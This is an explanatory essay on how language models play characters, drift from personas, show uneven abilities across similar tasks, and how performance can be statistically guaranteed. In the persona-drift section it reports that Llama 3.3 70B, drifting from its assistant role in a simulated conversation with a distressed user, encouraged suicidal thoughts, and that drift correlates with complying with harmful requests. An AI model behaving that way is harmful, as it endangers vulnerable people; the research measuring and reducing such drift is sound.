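A user might ask a model to play Sherlock Holmes and then talk to it for an hour. The model should write in Holmes's style, know only what Holmes could know, do what he would do, and stay in character for the whole hour. A model can meet one of these demands and fail another, so they need separate tests.

### Why a text predictor can play characters

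Novels, screenplays and interviews are full of dialogue, and predicting a speaker's next words means continuing in that speaker's voice. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, Nature, 2023) argues that chatbots work the same way. Before the user's first message, the developer inserts a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and may include sample dialogue. The model continues this text like a script, writing the assistant's lines.

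The assistant is therefore a character too, and post-training has made it the default one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in three open-weight models. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes internally. The roles differed mainly along one scale, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants. When the researchers shifted the activations of base models, which have had no post-training, in the assistant's direction, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the models had already learned in pretraining.

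Shanahan and colleagues compare a model to an improviser, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who thinks of an object has to stick with it, but a model normally doesn't choose one and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a prompt such as "you are a retired sailor" leaves most of the sailor's life open. The model fills it in during the conversation, so the user can steer the character far from where it started.

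Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that role-play normally requires an actor, such as an improviser, whose real intentions explain what the character does. If a model has no beliefs or intentions, something else has to explain why people can predict its behaviour by treating the character as if it had them. One answer is that the model has learned patterns from text written by people with minds. Shevlin finds this plausible for base models, which switch between voices, but less so for current assistants, which pursue goals, use tools and respond to new information.

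This is a reasonable objection to the view that a model is *merely* playing a role, but Shanahan and colleagues were careful not to assert that view. The objection matters less for measuring role-play, because a tester can check whether a character is consistent without deciding whether anyone is behind it.

### Sounding like one person in the room

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, tested whether models could sound like particular officials. They turned Zoom recordings of an appeals court, a school board and a district council into transcripts with named speakers, totaling 1.72 million words. Three open-weight models then played the officials in simulated meetings, using a description of each person and samples of their speech. For each official, the researchers trained a program to distinguish that person's remarks from everyone else's.

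When the models were only prompted, these programs accepted between 26% and 38% of the simulated remarks as the official's own, depending on the model. Fine-tuning the models on the transcripts raised this to between 51% and 58%. But when another program had to pick which official was speaking, it chose the intended one for only 23% to 31% of the fine-tuned models' remarks. Many of these remarks were plausible for the intended official but would have suited a colleague equally well.

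The programs may also have responded to an official's job, since a chair calls votes and a judge questions lawyers. If so, a model could pass by saying what any chair would say.

### Knowing only what the character knows

*TimeChara* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot that plays Harry Potter in his fifth year at school and mentions his wife, Ginny Weasley. Harry doesn't yet know whom he will marry, but the model's training data includes that information. More training data can make this kind of mistake more likely, because the model has to leave out more of what it has learned.

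*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models playing any of 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions fail to notice the limits of the character's knowledge, or notice them and answer anyway. In one set of questions, the model had to say whether the character had heard of something from a later time or another fictional world, and the right answer was always no. In a separate run, the model got a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and the option "I cannot answer that question", which was always the right choice.

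| Model | Recognised that the character wouldn't know | Declined the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% |

A model playing Cleopatra might deny having heard of the telephone and then correctly name its inventor. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 said its character didn't know someone and then picked the correct fact about them. Lucky guesses explain little of this. When the researchers had the model play that other person and asked a related question, it was right in 510 of those cases, so it had the information and did not suppress it in the original role.

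The multiple-choice format may encourage models to answer, since it looks like a quiz. The test also has no questions that the character should answer, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. Its 4,386 questions are set at particular points in eight novels. The character could answer 2,442 of them, and the model should refuse the rest. Without searching the novel, the model tested answered 36.4% of the answerable questions correctly and refused 38.2% of the others. Letting it search the novel raised correct answers to 63.8% but cut correct refusals to 10.0%, because the search returned facts from scenes the character never witnessed.

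Their own system gives each character a private memory of the scenes it took part in and the facts it could have learned. It got 68.1% of the answers and 81.2% of the refusals right. But the labels recording who knows each fact also determine which questions the character should refuse, so the system had something close to the answer key. The result shows that a model can stay within a character's knowledge when someone has marked the limits of that knowledge. The researchers marked them using a language model and manual checks, and someone would have to do the same for every new book.

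### Acting on a villain's motives

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models can play people with bad intentions. They chose 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave models a character profile and a scene to continue. A language model then listed every inconsistency between the continuation and the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. Each score started at 5 and lost half a point for every point of severity, with a small extra deduction for the worst lapse and a small bonus for longer dialogues.

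The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was from flawed but good characters to egoists, and villains scored only slightly lower than egoists.

In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, the queen hurled insults, and the king became enraged and started shoving and grabbing. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of calculated smiles and small provocations. Both versions are hostile, but only in GLM's do the characters use deceit to try to get something from each other.

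Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. The Claude models rank near the top for general conversation but score low as villains, which fits this explanation. But the study doesn't compare any model before and after safety training, and some of its figures don't fit. "Loyal" heroes drew an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.39 for "manipulative" villains. Deceit may also be harder to write than courage, because a deceitful character has to say one thing while wanting another.

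*ANIMASK* (2026) looks more directly at decisions by comparing what characters in simulated stories do with and without a description of their persona. Models acted in line with the persona 80% to 86% of the time, but at most decision points they would have done the same thing without the description. At the roughly one in four points where the persona called for something different, five of the six models followed it between 54% and 68% of the time, and Gemini followed it only 36% of the time.

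### Drifting back towards the assistant

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the character or manner it was told to keep. In an early measurement, Li and colleagues (2024) had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds, as Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Li and colleagues suggested that the model pays less attention to its original instructions as the conversation grows. If a persona description is 300 tokens long and each exchange adds 200, the description makes up 60% of the text after one exchange but only 7% after twenty. Attention isn't spread evenly over a text, so these figures show only the direction of the effect, not its size.

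Newer models drift out of character too, often towards their usual manner. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models through conversations of 100 turns. Sarcastic characters became less hostile and cold ones became warmer, both moving towards each model's default way of talking.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four language models rated the student's latest behaviour on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. When nobody intervened, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few of the assigned symptoms. Some of the fall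 may reflect a change of subject, since the raters saw only the latest messages and a student chatting about weekend plans has less opportunity to describe losing focus in class.

Other evidence suggests that models can maintain a persona. In *ANIMASK*, models with an explicit persona stayed consistent with their character's knowledge, relationships and traits throughout a story. They averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical run showed no decline. A story repeatedly puts the character in situations that call for the persona, which a friendly chat may not do.

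A test that only asks a model "who are you?" can miss drift that anyone reading the conversation would notice. Leins and colleagues note that models can still answer direct questions in ways that fit the persona after their spontaneous behaviour has changed. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a persona that is still represented in the conversation from one that is still speaking in the first person.

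### When the assistant drifts

The assistant can also drift from its own character. Lu and colleagues measured this drift along the line they had found between the assistant and the other roles. They had another language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models drifted only slightly when helping with code or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

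Where a reply fell on the line depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on a slow slide as the word "drift" suggests. The message's content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for a checklist or an edit kept the model near the assistant role. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience and requests for a particular author's voice moved it away, though some of this movement is what the user asked for.

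The farther models were from the assistant, the more likely they were to answer harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. In one test conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The character also matters. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. Let *h* be the list of internal numbers at one layer of the network, *v* the direction that points towards the assistant, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ a measure of how far *h* lies in that direction. The software replaces *h* with *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0). If the measure is below the threshold *τ*, this adds just enough of *v* to raise it to *τ*; otherwise *h* stays the same.

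Capping, which holds a model close to its assistant persona, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. It did not reduce performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but none of those tests asked the model to play a character. The method could easily make a model worse at playing a character such as Sherlock Holmes, so a company that sells role-play would need to measure that effect before using capping.

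### Reminding a model of its role

Most users can't change a model's internal numbers, but they can repeat their instructions. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder across 1,200 conversations. They sent some at fixed times and others only when the questionnaire score had moved too far from its starting point. In the most elaborate version, a second model compared the student's current and earlier behaviour and wrote an instruction about what to correct.

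| What the model received | When | Slower decline after the first chance to intervene | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed times | 22% | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 27% | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Full persona description | Fixed times | 35% | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Full persona description | After drift | 38% | 26.2 | 12.9 |
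| Instruction about specific behaviour | After drift | 87% | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Reminding the model only after it drifted from its role had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminder mattered more than the timing, and repeating the whole role description worked somewhat better than telling the model to remember it.

The 87% figure covers only the later part of the conversation, after the instructions could start to have an effect. Over the whole conversation, the student lost 7.7 points with specific instructions and 19.9 with none, a 61% reduction. By the researchers' fitted trend, the student had lost about six of those 7.7 points before the first instruction, so intervening earlier might help more than writing better instructions. The second model also saw the ratings for each item on the questionnaire that determined the final score, so it could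 tell the student to show exactly the behaviour the raters were looking for. The study doesn't show how well this would work on behaviour outside the questionnaire.

When two models talk to each other, one may also start to copy its partner, which researchers call echoing. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, reduced this with software that relabels every earlier message before each reply as coming from "self" or "partner", from the point of view of the model about to speak. The words and their order stay the same. Drift fell in all three models they tested, and human checkers found no remaining echoing. This suggests that some apparent failures of character happen because a model confuses its partner's lines with its own.

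Developers can also train a model to stay in role. According to Leins and colleagues, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) cut inconsistency by more than 55% by rewarding consistency over whole conversations. This training requires access to the model's weights, which companies don't provide for models such as GPT-5.5.

### Simulated people as evidence

Some researchers have models play people they can't easily recruit, such as survey respondents, students or officials. This requires more than a believable performance, because a simulated voter has to answer as real voters would.

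A simulated survey can be accurate about the overall result or about individual people's answers. Suppose 60% of people support a policy. A simulation that assigns support to a random 60% of its respondents gets the overall result exactly right, but on average it matches only 52% of real people's answers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). One that has everybody support the policy matches 60% of individual answers, but puts overall support at 100%. A close match on one measure is no evidence of a close match on the other, so *Simulating Public Opinion* compares LLMs with random forests, a conventional statistical method, on both.

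Simulated students tend to be too capable. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* found that models can act less able to fit a persona. But Leins and colleagues cite large-scale evidence that models still do well on questions when told to imitate struggling students, and misjudge which questions real learners find hard. Teachers who tutored simulated students complained that the students all used similarly complex language and showed little emotional response. Models failed in a similar way in CHARM, where they gave answers that their characters shouldn't have had.

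Fine-tuning on real behaviour helps with some of these problems. In Merrill and Srivastava's simulated meetings, models given only a prompt often talked without reaching a decision. When a vote was due, they attempted one in 9% to 17% of cases, compared with 30% to 55% after fine-tuning. People who saw a short real excerpt beside a simulated one picked out the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

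But fine-tuning did not reliably make the simulated officials vote in line with what they had said. When the transcripts included labels for actions such as proposing a motion, consistency between statements and votes fell after fine-tuning in all three models, with LLaMA's score dropping from 0.93 to 0.74. The estimates are imprecise, so the drop may not be real, but there was clearly no general improvement. The study also didn't check whether the simulated officials voted as the real ones did. It shows that the models learned how a school board meeting sounds and proceeds, but that is weak evidence about what the board would decide.

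The standard for success therefore depends on the purpose. In entertainment, the user decides whether the performance is good enough. A reader may not care that a pirate character has become less sarcastic after 80 messages, and can regenerate a reply in which Harry Potter knows things he shouldn't. Improvised details make a simulated person unreliable as evidence, but they can make a character more fun.

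A training simulation succeeds if the learner gets better at dealing with real cases. A simulated student whose symptoms fade within half an hour gives a teacher poor practice, however natural the conversation sounds. The learner can also be a model. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* describes how AMIE, a medical AI system, was trained on simulated consultations. One model played the patient, the doctor and a moderator, while a critic, also AMIE, gave the doctor feedback. The simulated patients need to be varied and medically plausible, but they don't have to match particular real people.

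Role-play has to meet the strictest standard when it is used for research, because the model's answers must match real people's closely enough to support a conclusion. Researchers can check this only where they already have data from real people. Leins and colleagues say simulation is especially valuable for groups that are hard to recruit, such as students with a particular intensity of symptoms. But those are also the groups with the least real data for checking whether the model plays them correctly.

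## Why does success on one task not carry over to a similar one?

In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but got it wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. He called this "jagged intelligence" (O'Toole, *Phrase*, 2026). One explanation is that some tasks are far more common than others in the training text. Another is that post-training improves some abilities more than others. A third concerns people, who expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's do.

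Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a way to measure jaggedness that makes the comparison with people explicit. For each task, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, subtract the average human score from the model's and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the results at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model that is equally far above or below people at everything scores zero. Their worked example uses two tasks:

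| Model | Competition mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Two tasks chosen to illustrate a formula can't show that Gemini's performance became more even overall. Also, the older model had already scored 13.2 out of 15 in mathematics, so its successor had little room to improve there.

### Common tasks and common answers

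A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, so a person who can undo a shift of 1 can also undo a shift of 2.

GPT-4 could decode some shift ciphers but rarely others, even though the same method solves them all. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts and told it which shift they had used. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3. It also decoded at least 50% with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with every other shift. Writers often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and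 a shift of 13 is a convention on online message boards.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. On one simple cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, its accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its wrong answers were often fluent, as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". One would expect this from a system trained mainly to produce probable text. But how common a shift is doesn't fully explain how well GPT-4 decodes it. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

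In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, but did worse on the rare versions when the tasks were made harder. For example, if every word in a list began with "i", the model was much better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It could form a word from the second letters of other words 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens than it did with first letters. So on some tasks, rarity now led to longer calculations rather than wrong answers.

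It is unclear how much of this effect remains in 2026 models, but the best-known examples have mostly disappeared. GPT-4 could count 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, a number that appears less often in text. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two, both Claude models, made no mistakes with or without reasoning. People have since used GPT-6 Astra to read historical ciphers much harder than shifting each letter by 2.

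Current models still sometimes solve the familiar version of a problem instead of the one in the prompt. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem required adapting a paper's equations from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas that hold only in five. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper, although the prompt specified different data.

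These errors resemble the ones in the cipher tests, but the frequency of the training text is probably not the cause. The agents made them when they could search the web. Without web access, Opus did not make its error, and Gemini and GLM went wrong in a different way. The paper they had found seems to have misled them more than anything they had memorised. (Each agent had only one attempt under each condition, so the difference could also be chance.)

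### What post-training rewards

Developers can automatically run a model's code against thousands of tests and reward whatever passes, but no program can check whether an apology sounds like the person sending it. Developers can therefore train some abilities much more intensively than others during post-training. Morris and colleagues suggest that rewarding checkable answers may increase jaggedness for this reason, but they don't test the idea.

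The evidence on whether gains carry over between tasks is mixed. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 18 scales of ability and knowledge. Models trained to reason were clearly better at mathematics and logic, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and working out what people think. The benefits of this training therefore spread beyond mathematics and code, but not to everything, since the models' knowledge depended mostly on their size.

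An earlier study led by Lexin Zhou, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), included nine pairs of models that differed only in post-training. The post-trained models were right more often and were less affected by rewording. They were also wrong more often, because they rarely declined to answer or gave a non-answer. Their successes followed human ideas of difficulty less closely than the base models' did. This is the most direct evidence that post-training can make a model's performance less even, but the models date from 2022 and 2023. The drop in non-answers is also partly harmless, since a base model's non-answer can simply be more questions rather than a cautious refusal.

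For ordinary prose, developers rely on ratings, which can favour a single voice. Suppose 40% of raters like a warm tone best, 35% a plain one and 25% a dry one. A model that always writes in the warm tone matches a rater's favourite 40% of the time, while one that varies its tone in proportion to raters' tastes does so only 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²). Training on these ratings would favour the warm tone everywhere, although most raters prefer another. Developers usually limit how far such training can change a model, which weakens the effect.

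This would explain why failures in editing, style transfer and role-play all left the text closer to the model's usual manner than the user wanted. When asked only to correct grammar, models moved student essays towards the same sort of prose. When asked for another author's style, they lost the original writer's voice without acquiring the new one. When playing sarcastic or cold characters, they gradually became friendlier.

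Some results support the link between post-training and these habits. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's books made its imitations much harder to detect as AI-written, so its usual voice was evidently a habit it could drop. Rewarding a model for small repairs greatly reduced its unnecessary changes to code. These experiments show that later training can remove such habits, but not that post-training created them. Testing that would require giving one model the same tasks before and after post-training, which none of these studies did. A fair comparison is hard to make because base models often don't follow instructions at all.

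Post-training also can't explain every failure on these tasks. A model playing the young Harry Potter mentions his future wife because it learned about her in pretraining. When a model changes a number but doesn't update a sentence that depends on it, the mistake is unrelated to the model's usual voice.

### What people infer from one success

Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, because many human skills rely on the same underlying abilities. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls extending this inference to AI a "fallacy of composition", in which people take success at a narrow task as evidence of broad competence. One danger it mentions is that people may rely on a companion chatbot during a mental health crisis.

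Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They asked each participant how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore focused on pairs likely to change it, and collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 tasks.

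They explain why this matters with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If users recognise the first model's limits, they give it only arithmetic, and it is always right. If they see the second model succeed and assume it can do all mathematics, they may give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. It would then be right only two-thirds of the time, even though it can do more than the first model.

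Vafa and colleagues used their survey data to predict which questions people would give to real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people were expected to give them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. These results are predictions about use, but the trial with consultants found a similar problem among professionals at work.

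In the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, models generally did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, but they also got easy questions wrong. The researchers tested addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule, with 15 wordings of each request. No LLaMA model answered 60% of even the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though it was almost perfect on easy and medium science questions.

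People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even when the questions weren't hard. They checked reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. The study included no reasoning models, and newer models probably make far fewer mistakes on such questions. But a user who checks only the hard answers will still miss any mistakes in the easy ones.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off using an AI tool. Each of the 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

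Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The type of diagram the tool had failed on made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a gap that could easily be chance. People also seem to have reacted weakly to the number of failures. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same, the value of the chance to use it would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 35 to 25, but bids fell by only 6. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their ability to do that.

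Anthis and colleagues suggest that a model's uneven abilities matter less than whether people can learn where it succeeds and fails. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't write a sentence, but nobody finds it unpredictable. People's expectations affect which tasks they give a model and which failures surprise them, but they don't cause the failures.

### A basic limit, or gaps that close?

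According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, jaggedness arguably comes from the nature of LLMs. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she argues that their odd failures have persisted as the systems have improved. One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the five kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. Apple researchers found that adding irrelevant remarks like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse.

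Mitchell contrasts models that passively predict text with people, who have bodies and motives and learn by acting on the world. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. But Sutskever has also argued that predicting text teaches a model about the world, so he doesn't fully share her diagnosis. More training might still fix a particular failure, even though models learn differently from people.

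The alternative is that these are gaps that close with training. Letter counting and rare ciphers support this view, and so do the latest results in physics. The problems in *TheoPhysEval* would typically take a world expert about a day or less. These are the numbers each agent solved out of 50:

| Agent's model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
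| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost less than $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues first thought it had failed several more problems, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions. The problems came from eleven areas, including fluid flow, particle physics and black holes, and the researchers doubt any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, so its performance is consistent across this kind of work.

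But all the problems have definite answers that a program can check, and most require applying a known method in a new setting. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists also have to build theories, decide which questions to ask and turn those questions into calculations. In their experience, agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting, and at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. They acknowledge that they haven't measured this. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models derive and extend published results, also reports failures of theoretical structure and missing arguments, as well as mistakes in algebra.

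Whole fields show a similar contrast. Chandra and colleagues report that agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A person with these calculating skills would probably be a good physicist in other ways too. The pattern fits the post-training explanation, because agents do best at the work that is easiest to check and reward.

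The evidence suggests that training closes individual gaps. It is less clear that models have begun to generalise as people do, since a developer can close a gap by training on that task. But such training can't easily explain how a model solved a problem nobody had solved before. If models have a basic limit, it hasn't stopped them from producing original mathematics, and it is more likely to appear in work where nobody can specify the right answer in advance.

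### Predicting failure from the task

Two tasks can look similar to a user but make different demands on a model. The general scales that Zhou and colleagues developed are meant to reveal such differences before anyone runs the model. Each scale measures one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, from 0 to 5 or more. One scale measures how unusual a question is, which mattered a lot in the cipher tests. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

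A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. One small reasoning model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, demands only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model scored 90.5%. Questions in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, demand around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scored 13.3%. Both benchmarks are described as tests of mathematical reasoning, so someone who knew only their descriptions might have expected similar scores.

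The researchers then trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer each question correctly. The program's discrimination score was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The Princeton reliability tests applied the same measure to agents' own confidence, and the most accurate agent scored barely above chance (0.5), though on different tasks.

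Suppose a model gets 84% of questions right, as OpenAI's o1 did here, and a person takes over the 20% of questions with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a predictor with a score of 0.84 would catch about 60% of the model's errors and cut the error rate on the remaining questions from 16% to 8%. On an unfamiliar benchmark, where the score is 0.75, it would catch about 47% of errors and leave an error rate of nearly 11%, which is useful but still lets more than half of the errors reach the user.

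Predictions got worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models, which matter most now. An earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports that the score fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since a program can't learn where a strong model fails if the model rarely does. All 15 models are of o1's generation or older.

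The questions also required little written expression or understanding of other people, so the scales have had little testing on the abilities needed to edit, imitate an author or play a character.

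## Can performance on a task be guaranteed?

To guarantee a model's performance on a task, someone has to state the task exactly, say which inputs the claim covers, and then either prove the claim or run enough tests to support it. Everyday requests differ in how far anyone can meet the first condition:

| Request | What someone can state exactly | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling | The dictionary, the variety of English, and that every correct word stays | A few cases, such as "there" for "their" |
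| Make it warmer | That prices, dates and names stay the same | Whether the result is warmer, and whether it is too warm |
| Be this character | Facts the character must not know, if someone lists them | Nearly everything else the character says or does |

A company could make "warmer" measurable by asking ten customers to compare each rewritten email with the original and counting the rewrite as a success if at least eight prefer it. The company could then guarantee a success rate, but that rate would measure what customers like, which may not be what the sender wanted. Performance in role-play is harder to guarantee because the input is a whole conversation. Nobody can list everything a user might say in an hour, so even the range of inputs is difficult to state.

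### What a clean run of tests supports

The figure of 3,000 clean letters for a failure rate below 0.1% comes from a short calculation. If a model fails on a share *r* of letters, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all come back right is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is about 5% for these numbers. In general the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the number of letters needed by more than half:

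| Claimed failure rate | Letters needed with no failures | Letters needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Under 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A model has to fail much less often than the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on 0.05% of letters satisfies the 0.1% claim, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 letters without a failure. A model that fails on 0.01% has a 74% chance.

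The tester also has to choose the prompt before drawing the letters. If a company tries 20 prompts that all have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and tests each on a separate set of 3,000 letters, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. Grading mistakes also weaken the claim. If the graders overlook one failure in five, 3,000 apparent successes support only the weaker claim that the failure rate is below 0.125%.

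All this evidence concerns one model, one prompt and one source of letters. A new version of the model can fail on letters that the old one handled correctly, even if it is better on average. The rewording tests on agents showed that a new prompt can matter as much.

A change in users can make the claim false even if the model and prompt stay the same. Say a model fails on 5% of letters with medical terms and 0.05% of all others. If 1% of the letters are medical, the overall failure rate is just under 0.1%. If a hospital signs up and the medical share rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to about 1%, ten times the promised limit. The company would need a new sample of letters to support a new claim.

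### Two proofs about hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement made by a model. Two theoretical results about hallucination seem to rule out performance guarantees altogether.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) represents a task as a computable function *f* that gives exactly one right answer, *f*(*s*), to every possible prompt *s*. The model learns *f* from examples of prompts with their right answers. It counts as hallucinating if, however many examples it has seen, it still gets at least one prompt wrong.

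The proof lists all the models in some large class, at every stage of their training, and all possible prompts. It then defines *f* so that the right answer to the first prompt differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one prompt. A variation makes every model wrong on infinitely many prompts. Applying it to a list of one model extends the result to any model a computer can run.

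The proof defines the function *f* only so that it differs from the models' answers. The theorem therefore shows that every model has some task it can't learn perfectly, but not that spelling correction is such a task. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable for LLMs used as general problem solvers. That is a fair objection to anyone who promises correct answers to every question, though few users need that promise.

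A system can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail too rarely to matter. A calculator that fails only on numbers with more than a thousand digits fails on infinitely many inputs, but a shopper will never enter one of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same distinction in its title.

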